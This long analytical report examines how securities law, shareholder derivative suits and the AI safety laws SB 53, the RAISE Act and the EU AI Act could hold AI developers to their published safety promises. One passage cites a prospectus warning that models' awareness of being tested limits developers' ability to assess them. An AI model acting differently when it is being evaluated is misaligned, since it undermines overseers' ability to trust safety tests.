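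Silence is usually lawful. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate the main part of Rule 10b-5 just by failing to mention something. A developer that skipped a promised test and didn't disclose that would violate this part of the rule only if its silence made another statement misleading.

The law is stricter about a registration statement, the document (including the prospectus) that a company files to sell shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for a material falsehood in that document even if nobody meant to deceive. Directors and the banks that underwrite the shares are also liable unless they can show they took reasonable care.

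The type of claim can decide a case. In March 2026 a court dismissed fraud claims against the software company C3.ai but kept a narrow claim about its public offering documents, according to Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026).

To recover under Section 11, buyers must show that their shares came from the offering, and the law measures their loss from the offer price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November, Hindustan Times reported. Someone who bought at the opening price and sold at $70 would lose $41.50 a share but could recover at most $13. The offering totalled 1.127 billion shares, including some sold by existing shareholders, according to Anthropic (2026), so the most the company could owe under Section 11 is about $93.5 billion.

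### Safety claims at Boeing, Vale and Massey

After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the company issued a press release calling the model "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". An internal review had already found a safety problem with the plane's flight-control software, which Boeing was redesigning. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay the SEC $200 million, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million. Neither admitted wrongdoing, and the SEC accused them of negligence rather than deliberate fraud.

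The Brazilian mining company Vale told investors that it followed the strictest international practices and that independent auditors had certified all its dams as stable. Its dam at Brumadinho collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had deceived auditors to obtain the dam's stability certificates and had known for years that the dam fell short of international standards. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million, again without admitting the claims.

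Private investors have also recovered money over safety statements. Massey Energy, a US coal company, repeatedly said that safety came first and published an accident rate lower than the industry's. An explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010. Investors sued, alleging that the accident rate was false. A federal judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million.

In all three cases, someone could compare what the company said with a record, such as an internal review, an audit or an accident count. An AI developer takes the same kind of risk if it writes that a model passed a named test. All three cases also followed deaths. A developer could misreport a test for years without facing a suit if nothing went wrong.

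### Praise, opinions and predictions

Courts ignore "puffery", praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, which had promoted its high standards before its chief executive broke its ethics code. The judges held that such a code is "inherently aspirational". Investors who sued the health insurer Cigna over its claims about legal compliance lost in 2019 for similar reasons.

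Many AI safety statements are vague. Anthropic cites its commitment to AI safety and responsibility on the cover of its prospectus, but no one could measure that commitment. Boeing's boast was nearly as vague, but the company knew a specific fact that made the boast misleading. Vagueness is therefore a weaker defence for a company that already has bad test results.

The Supreme Court set out a separate test for opinions in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement. An opinion can mislead if the speaker does not hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Google DeepMind's judgement that a risk is "acceptable" is an opinion. An investor could challenge it without proving that the company disbelieved it, for instance by showing that managers had concealed objections raised by the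 company's own testers.

Promises about the future have more protection. A 1995 law shields forward-looking statements, including plans, if the company attaches meaningful warnings or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. It does not cover statements about the present or past, or forward-looking statements made in connection with an initial public offering.

### Warning of a risk that has already happened

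Companies protect themselves by warning investors about what might go wrong, but the warning can mislead if it already has. In March 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed private data from up to half a million accounts. An internal memo warned that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October.

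In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over those two reports but dismissed their complaints about Alphabet's more general statements on privacy. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

The law on this point is not fully settled. Another appeals court has held, in an unpublished ruling, that a warning about the future cannot mislead investors about the present because it does not describe the present. The Supreme Court took up the question in a case against Facebook but dismissed the case in November 2024 without answering the question.

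An AI developer should therefore mention past incidents as well as possible dangers. Anthropic partly did this by citing recent cybersecurity incidents to illustrate the risks of autonomous models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. An investor could still ask whether the company knew of worse incidents that it left out.

### Suits over AI claims

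Investors now often sue over AI, mostly alleging that a company exaggerated what its product could do or how much money it would make. Cornerstone Research, a litigation consultancy, counted seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026, according to Legal 500. The allegations include overstated AI abilities, hidden costs and attempts to inflate a share price. None of the cases Legal 500 describes is about a company breaking its safety framework.

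The closest case involves Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners. Investors said the company had overstated how well the scanners worked and had recorded revenue improperly, and in April 2026 it sought approval for a $15 million settlement. Other suits have failed because the complaint was too general. In August 2026 a judge dismissed claims that TELUS International had exaggerated its AI abilities, because the company did have some AI abilities and the investors had not identified a specific false claim about a product.

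Shareholders' odds in AI suits are hard to estimate. Mondaq's *Year In Review* reported that AI suits filed between 2020 and 2023 were 30% to 50% less likely than other securities suits to be disposed of by courts at an early stage. According to Legal 500, too few cases have ended for such figures to predict much.

The SEC has also acted against exaggerated AI claims. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. The agency has stepped back from such cases under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Legal 500 cites. That leaves more of the enforcement to private investors, who have to prove more than the SEC does.

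A candid warning about AI's dangers can protect a company from suits by its investors but help others sue it. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco court to block development of their AI models. The groups, which are not suing as shareholders, quote executives' own warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the danger, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

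### Anthropic's promise to pace

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he wrote that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems". He said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that the systems were safe and would stay under human control. He in effect called the pledge "unequivocal" and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

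Anthropic gave investors a more qualified account in its prospectus. As thezvi reads the October version, the company would let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals did, but would carry out the rest of Amodei's pacing plan only if the whole industry did the same. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that a September draft called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic also told investors that it decides on releases case by case and may delay, restrict or withhold a model.

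The two accounts can be reconciled. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's September essay, it said his call concerned models able to fully automate AI research. But Amodei's listing-day pledge is not limited to such models and does not depend on what competitors do.

Such models may also arrive soon. In an amendment filed on 2 November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

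Anthropic's registration statement took effect on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026). Section 11 therefore covers the prospectus but not the message Amodei published the next day, which investors would have to challenge under Rule 10b-5.

| Statement | Where | Main test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team checks each model for hacking abilities before release | Prospectus | Was it true on 18 November? | Unlawful if Anthropic had skipped a significant check |
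| Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold | Prospectus | Had it already happened? | Misleading if Anthropic had already concluded that it had |
| Safety measures "could slow our capability gains" | Prospectus | Had it already happened? | Probably lawful unless a serious slowdown was under way |
| "we will pace the training and deployment" | Message | Did Amodei mean it? | Probably lawful |
| "We will not bend" to pressure | Message | Is it specific enough? | Probably puffery |

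The strongest claim would concern the hacking checks. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes them as part of the release process set out in the filing. The team either did these checks before each release or did not, and an investor would not have to prove that anyone lied. The threshold is harder to challenge because Anthropic wrote the definition and judges whether it has met it. The line about slower gains, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, warns investors about the downside of being careful.

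The pledge to pace is more specific than ordinary praise, and Amodei, the chief executive, made it on the day millions of people could first buy the shares. Investors could reasonably care about it because a long delay would be expensive. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. But Amodei set no test or deadline, and the company decides when it is confident, so a judge might still call the pledge puffery.

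If the statement survived that test, investors would have to prove that Amodei did not mean it on 19 November. A change of mind in March 2027 would not be enough. The best evidence would be an internal plan to release a model on a fixed date regardless of the safety test results.

Anthropic might not be able to rely on the 1995 protection for statements about plans, because the offering closed on 20 November and investors could argue that the message was part of it. The company would reply that the message was meant to mark the listing, not to sell shares. Even without that protection, a judge could read the pledge alongside the warnings in the prospectus. Anyone who had agreed to buy at $83 before the message appeared could not claim to have relied on it.

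Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must also show a loss. The rule protects the money of people who bought shares, so it cannot punish a broken safety promise that was profitable. If Anthropic broke a safety promise by rushing out a model in March and the model sold well, the shares would probably rise and investors would have no loss to sue over. They could bring a claim only if an accident or a leak revealed the truth and the price fell.

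The contradiction could also hurt Anthropic if Amodei was sincere. If the company had already decided by 18 November to slow down alone, a prospectus that made slowing down depend on the whole industry would have understated the chance of a costly delay. But Anthropic's warning that it might hold models back would be a good defence.

Anthropic's long list of dangers generally helps it legally. It warned, for example, that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, said in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that such disclosures limit the company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. But they also make it harder to explain how the company would become confident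 that a model is safe. In the September draft, Anthropic said that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess them.

### What companies must tell investors about AI

The SEC has no disclosure rule specifically about AI safety. Its general rules require listed companies to describe their business, the main risks of owning the shares, and trends likely to affect their results. A developer would have to disclose an AI danger if it were material to the company, but not simply because it threatened the public.

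A rule on cyberattacks, which could matter more, requires companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of the weights of Anthropic's best model would very likely qualify, but a failed safety test would not, because nobody would have broken in.

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended asking companies to define what they mean by AI, say how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. The proposal would not have required developers to say whether they had followed their safety frameworks. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, responded that the existing rules were flexible enough. He wants less disclosure overall, and in January 2026 he invited suggestions for cutting back Regulation S-K, the SEC's main list of what companies must report.

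### Laws that require a safety framework

Three newer laws deal with safety directly, so a regulator can act without showing that investors lost money.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Much the same | General-purpose models, with extra duties normally above 10^25 calculations |
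| Main duties fall on | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers of any size that supply such models in the EU |
| Public documents | Framework and a report on each new model | Framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of safety documents, only where needed to manage risk |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
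| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering its danger thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside testers. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* says the developer must also publish its assessments of catastrophic risk with each new model. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger.

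The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the law excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek a fine, and shareholders cannot sue under the law, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The fine is trivial, since Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. But an official finding that a developer had lied about safety could be valuable evidence for a securities suit.

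A developer can also choose which of its promises become enforceable. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document. The attorney general could fine Anthropic for breaking a commitment in the compliance framework, but would have a weaker case if the commitment appeared only in the voluntary policy.

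The first public dispute arose within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The attorney general does not appear to have announced a fine in this or any other case under SB 53. The dispute shows that loose wording can help a developer defend itself even when its promise has legal force.

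**New York.** The legislature passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to replace much of it with terms close to California's. The act is not yet in force. Once it is, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

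On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to California's SB 53. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though Congress or a court could override one. Neither appears to have done so with SB 53 so far.

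California is considering stricter rules. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the state proposed safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers to fill a federal "gap". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, left requirements for outside audits out of that law but has predicted that they could return.

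**The European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply whatever the developer's own framework says. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a recognised way to comply. Signatories must write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release.

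Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act but must show in some other way that it does.

The maximum fine is 3% of revenue, which for Alphabet would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue of just over $400 billion. The Commission has been able to impose such fines only since August 2026 and does not seem to have announced one. Shareholders will struggle to use the code themselves, because the full framework and model reports go to the AI Office in confidence.

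### Lying, breaking and withdrawing

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every major model before release, then releases one without those tests. The legal result depends on what else the developer does.

| What the developer does | US securities law | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the experts tested the model | Fraud, if deliberate or reckless and material | Fine | Fine, if it misled the AI Office |
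| Admits the breach or stays silent | Usually lawful | Fine | Fine, if it failed to control the risk |
| Drops the promise before the release | Usually lawful | Lawful, if it publishes the change and its reasons | Fine, if the remaining safeguards are too weak |

It can be hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise or withdrawn it. In 2023 Anthropic committed to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision, which had dropped the commitment. The main list of changes omitted this, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

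SB 53 would now require a more open explanation, because a developer that materially changes the framework it publishes under the law must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's published reasons for weakening its voluntary policy in February 2026 would probably have been enough, since the state has no power under the law to reject a change because the developer justified it poorly.

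The developer also does not have to give its reasons before it acts. It could drop the promise of outside testing on a Monday, release the model that Friday, and publish them three weeks later.

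## Can shareholders sue directors for neglecting safety?

Shareholders can sue directors who make no honest effort to oversee a critical safety risk, or who knowingly ignore a warning about one. Such suits ended in settlements of $237.5 million at Boeing and $190 million at Meta. But directors who try to oversee safety and do it badly are almost never held liable. At SpaceX, hardly anyone owns enough shares to sue.

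### The business judgment rule

When directors' misconduct costs a company money, the right to sue them belongs to the company. A shareholder can bring the claim on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. The shareholder has to show that the directors breached a duty but, unlike in a securities fraud suit, does not have to show that anyone made a false statement.

Most of these suits fail because of the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors made a decision in good faith, on adequate information and in what they believed was the company's interest. A shareholder who cannot rebut that presumption loses, however badly the decision turned out. The rule exists because judges know less about business than directors do, and because directors who had to pay for every honest mistake would avoid worthwhile risks.

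The duty of oversight covers directors who made no decision about a problem, either because they had no way of learning about it or because they learned of it and ignored it.

### How the duty developed

Caremark International, a healthcare company, paid doctors who referred patients to it, though federal law restricted such payments. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the misconduct. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, because he thought the claims were weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting legal problems to them.

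In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court dismissed the suit because the bank had a working compliance system, even though it had missed this problem. The court also held that directors breach the duty only if they know they are not doing their job. This makes the breach a form of disloyalty, so the usual exemption from damages for carelessness does not protect them.

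Directors can breach their duty of oversight by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it or the warnings it produces. *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) points out that both kinds of breach depend on how information reaches the board. Both also require bad faith, which Delaware courts define as an intentional failure to act or a conscious disregard of one's responsibilities, so gross negligence is not enough.

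For years shareholders almost never won such suits. That changed with a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker. In 2014 the company had ten positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Managers knew about the tests, but the minutes of that year's board meetings do not mention them. Three people died in the outbreak that followed, and the company recalled all its products.

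A lower court dismissed a shareholder's suit, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety controls and that the shareholder was really complaining that they had not worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Chief Justice Strine (2019) wrote that the board appeared to have made no effort of its own to oversee food safety. It had no food-safety committee, set aside no regular time for the subject and did not require managers to report on it. After this case, a board could no longer rely on managers' compliance with regulations when a risk was central to the business.

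Boeing's board made similar mistakes at a much larger company. None of its committee charters mentioned aircraft safety, according to Judge Zurn's opinion in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Directors did not have to attend the board's first call after the first 737 MAX crash. They accepted the chief executive's assurances that the plane was safe and did not set aside time to discuss its safety until April 2019, after the second crash.

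Zurn allowed shareholders to pursue both kinds of claim. She held that the first crash was a warning because the directors could hardly have missed it. A widely reported AI accident might therefore count as one too. The directors' own words also helped to show bad faith. One recalled in an email that another company where he was a director began every board meeting with product safety.

### Why Boeing's board won the second time

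Shareholders sued again after the panel blowout of January 2024, and the same judge dismissed that suit on 13 August 2026. Zurn (2026) noted in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that by then the board discussed safety at every meeting and its new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years.

The shareholders filled 95 pages with reports that they said should have alarmed the directors. Zurn found that most described general manufacturing problems that managers were already working on, and that some were unrelated to the missing bolts that caused the accident. Under her test, as summarised in Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a warning can make directors liable only if it clearly signals illegality or impending damage to the company, the directors consciously ignore it, and it closely relates to the harm that followed.

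The decision has a sensible basis, because punishing a board for receiving detailed reports would teach other boards to ask for fewer. But it also lets directors satisfy the law by meeting often and hearing about problems, even if nobody solves them. Boeing's board received a report that work to stop employees wrongly certifying manufacturing steps had not yet produced meaningful improvement, and the rate of wrong certifications had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023. Zurn saw this as a risk under active management. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, lawyers at Fried Frank, think the ruling may narrow directors' liability (*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*).

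Shareholders of most AI developers would find it hard to show that the board had no system at all for overseeing safety. Anthropic resembles Blue Bell in depending on one kind of product, but it has a safety and risk committee. Alphabet's board says that all its directors oversee AI. Shareholders would probably have a stronger case with evidence that directors ignored a specific warning.

### Does ignoring a safety framework breach the duty?

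Delaware courts treat breaking the law very differently from taking a business risk. For an AI developer, the argument runs as follows:

1. Directors are liable for poor oversight only if they act in bad faith.
2. Courts can find bad faith when directors knowingly let the company break the law, but they almost never find it when directors let the company take a lawful business risk.
3. If no law requires a company to follow its safety framework, ignoring the framework is a lawful business risk.
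4. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law.
5. Directors who knowingly let the company ignore a voluntary framework are therefore probably safe, while directors who knowingly let it ignore the one published under SB 53 may be liable.

The second premise has strong support. In 2020 hackers working for Russia got into software made by SolarWinds and used it to reach government agencies. Shareholders accused the company's directors of neglecting cybersecurity, but a Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2022 because the directors had not let the company break any law. The judge treated how much to spend on stopping outside criminals as a business decision. The directors of an AI developer whose model weights were stolen could use the same defence.

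Shareholders have a slim chance of holding directors liable even without a statute. The SolarWinds judge could imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable over business risk alone, though no Delaware court had found one. A board that knowingly risked thousands of lives might be extreme enough. In *Marchand*, the court also described the duty as covering a company's operational viability as well as its legal compliance. But Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulations, so neither case shows what a court would do without them.

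The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that no AI statute clearly tells companies what to do when they adopt AI tools, and that the duty of oversight fills the gap. This gives directors a good reason to set up a reporting system, but it is a weaker reason to hold them liable for a particular release, because shareholders would still have to prove that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Matera also accepts in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that liability still requires bad faith, although courts look harder at risks central to the business.

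Another objection is that a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. A company that tells customers it follows its framework when it does not may break consumer-protection or fraud law. Directors who knew about the false statement could be liable for allowing it.

The fourth premise also helps shareholders less than it seems to, because directors can honestly believe the company has complied when the wording is loose. But directors cannot defend themselves by saying the profit was worth the small fine. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine-safety laws, a Delaware judge wrote that directors are disloyal if they knowingly break the law for profit.

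European law could strengthen the case for holding directors responsible. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act undermines some of the reasons for deferring to boards, even though it does not regulate boards directly. The Act creates an expectation that companies will assess risks in advance and record how they oversee their systems. A director who ignored those steps would find it harder to claim that nobody knew what good oversight looked like.

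### A skipped test

Suppose Alphabet's framework under SB 53 requires outsiders to test each major model's hacking abilities before release. Internal auditors tell the board's risk committee that managers have skipped the test for one such model and plan to release it in two weeks. The release goes ahead, and three months later criminals use the model to shut down hospitals. Alphabet pays $3 billion to settle the resulting claims.

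| What the directors did | Likely result of a suit |
|---|---|
| Read the report and did nothing | It could go ahead |
| Decided that the sales were worth the fine | It could go ahead |
| Believed managers who said another test met the requirement | Dismissed, if the belief was honest |
| Ordered the test, but managers released the model without it | Dismissed |
| Never received the report | Dismissed, unless the board had no system for overseeing AI safety |

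Even directors who did nothing would probably win if a voluntary policy alone had required the test. They would also probably win if the skipped test had concerned biological weapons, because that test would have had little to do with an attack on hospitals. If nobody had misused the model, the company would have lost at most a small fine, so shareholders would have little to sue over.

Asking one question for appearances would not protect directors. In January 2026 a Delaware judge let a suit proceed against directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, a property brokerage, over their response to reports of sexual assault. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*, superficial steps that leave the problem in place may not be enough.

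### Getting the evidence

Shareholders need detailed facts before a court will let them demand documents from the other side. In June 2025 Zurn refused to let the Boeing shareholders use even documents the parties had already exchanged in a related federal case. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility* explains that this leaves requesting company records before suing as the main way to find evidence.

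In March 2025, Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can request to investigate wrongdoing. They can still get formal records such as board minutes, but they generally cannot get emails unless they show a compelling need and the formal records are not enough. Some of the best evidence against Boeing's directors in 2021 came from their emails.

In the example, the auditors' report would be the most important document. The 2025 law covers papers given to directors in connection with actions they took, so Alphabet might argue that it doesn't have to hand over a report the directors never acted on. Messages between the testers would be even harder to get. Shareholders might have an easier time if the board had never discussed AI safety, because the minutes would show that, as they did at Blue Bell.

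### Asking the board to sue itself

Because the claim belongs to the company, shareholders must first ask the board to bring it. They can skip this "demand" only by showing that at least half of the directors could not consider it impartially. The usual reasons are that those directors would probably be liable themselves or are too close to someone who would be.

A single director can decide whether a suit goes ahead. In the Blue Bell case, the shareholder had to raise doubt about the impartiality of eight directors, and the lower court counted only seven. The Supreme Court added an eighth, a former finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family.

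At Alphabet, shareholders would have to show that five of the ten directors knew about the report or could not be impartial. If the report reached only the three-member risk committee, they would have to show this for two more directors. The suit could therefore fail even if the whole committee had acted in bad faith.

Officers also owe a duty of oversight, but the demand requirement protects them too. In 2021 Zurn let the claim against Boeing's directors proceed but dismissed the claim against its officers, because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to sue the officers.

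### Who pays, and who gets the money

| Company | Alleged neglect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell | Listeria in ice cream | $60 million settlement, 2020 |
| Boeing | 737 MAX crashes | $237.5 million settlement and reforms, approved 2022 |
| Meta | Privacy violations | $190 million settlement and policy changes, approved 2026 |
| eXp World | Sexual assault reports | Survived a motion to dismiss, January 2026 |
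| Boeing | Panel blowout | Dismissed, August 2026 |

The Meta case began after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Shareholders accused the board of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations and of agreeing to pay regulators $5 billion to shield Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. They originally sought at least $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

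In July 2025 the Meta case became the first with *Caremark* claims to reach trial. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) reported that the parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to give evidence. The settlement was less than 3% of the sum the plaintiffs first sought and roughly a day's profit for Meta.

The money went to Meta, not to the shareholders who sued. An investor who owned 0.01% of the company gained at most about $19,000, through a tiny rise in the value of their shares. The incentive to bring such a case comes largely from lawyers' fees, which courts usually award out of the money recovered.

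Insurers paid the Meta directors' $190 million settlement, so it cost the directors nothing personally, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*. Insurers also covered Boeing's $237.5 million settlement. Directors seldom risk their own savings in these suits, but they still have other reasons to fear them, including bad publicity and possibly having to answer questions under oath.

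The reforms in a settlement may do more for safety than the money. Boeing's settlement required it to appoint at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair. A settlement with an AI developer could require managers to show directors the results of dangerous-capability tests before each release, which no shareholder proposal could force a board to accept.

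### Texas and mandatory arbitration

SpaceX is incorporated in Texas and Microsoft in Washington state. The other four listed developers are incorporated in Delaware. Any shareholder of a Delaware company who owned shares when the misconduct happened can generally bring an oversight claim, however small the holding.

| Limit | SpaceX | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower access to records since 2025 | Yes | Yes |
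| Minimum stake for derivative suits | 3% | None for oversight claims |
| Ban on class actions | Yes | No |
| Mandatory arbitration of some claims | Yes | No, and Delaware law restricts it |

A May 2025 Texas law lets companies bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than 3% of their shares. At SpaceX's offering valuation of $1.77 trillion, a 3% stake is worth about $53 billion. Norway's sovereign wealth fund would need sixty times the stake it held in June to reach that threshold. SpaceX also applies a 3% minimum to most shareholder proposals, according to its prospectus, the *S-1/A*.

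A federal judge in Texas enforced such a limit for the first time in March 2026. A shareholder had written to Southwest Airlines to complain about its decision to end free checked bags. A&O Shearman's *Texas Court Upholds First SB 29 Shareholding Threshold Bylaw* (2026) reports that Southwest's board adopted the 3% minimum after receiving his letter, and that the judge then dismissed his suit because of that minimum. Unless an appeals court disagrees, a Texas board that learns of a complaint about AI safety could raise the threshold before the shareholder sues.

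A shareholder who met the 3% ownership threshold would still have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. That might be easier than meeting the threshold if SpaceX's directors had knowingly let xAI break SB 53.

SpaceX's bylaws also restrict other suits. They send most shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court or, if that court is unavailable, generally to private arbitration. The SEC had long discouraged companies from requiring arbitration with shareholders, but it dropped its opposition in September 2025. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* reports that fraud claims under Rule 10b-5 would ultimately go to arbitration, while Section 11 claims over the prospectus would go to the Texas court.

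The ban on class actions may matter more than arbitration. Suppose a false safety statement costs a million SpaceX investors $2,000 each. Almost none of them could afford to sue alone, even though any large law firm would want their combined $2 billion claim. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, thinks the ban could be challenged when it applies in court, because the federal law protecting arbitration agreements would not clearly cover it. No court had ruled on SpaceX's bylaws when he discussed them, and he knew of only one other public company, Zion Oil & Gas, that had added an arbitration bylaw since the SEC changed its policy.

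Companies incorporated in Delaware could also move their incorporation to another state. As Morris James (2026), a Delaware law firm, explains, the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule in a 2025 case about TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada, whose law protects directors more. On the facts alleged, the court did not accept that lower exposure to future suits was a special benefit for the controlling shareholder. Page and Brin have enough votes to approve such a move at Alphabet, and Zuckerberg has enough at Meta.

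### Suits about AI so far

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Shareholders have since filed several derivative suits connected with AI, but none of those described here is about a breach of a safety framework.

In October a shareholder sued the directors and officers of Super Micro Computer over an alleged scheme to send AI technology to China in breach of export controls (Lotshaw, 2026, *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions*). A suit reported on 4 December accuses Oracle's board of hiding the financial risks of building AI data centres (Corso, 2026, *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks*).

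The most relevant case is against Alphabet. In a California federal suit reported on 12 November, shareholders allege that the board ignored warnings that the company was unlawfully training AI models on creative works, images and voiceprints (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). Because they allege violations of copyright and biometric-privacy law, the shareholders don't have to argue that a business risk was too great. But US judges have disagreed about when training on copyrighted work is legal, so the directors can reply that they honestly believed the training was legal.

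## How well do outside scorecards show whether promises are kept?

Outside scorecards show fairly well what AI companies have promised and published. They are much weaker evidence of whether a company kept its promises, because the scorers work mainly from documents the companies wrote. The scorecards usually rank the same large developers highest and lowest, but they often differ on the rest.

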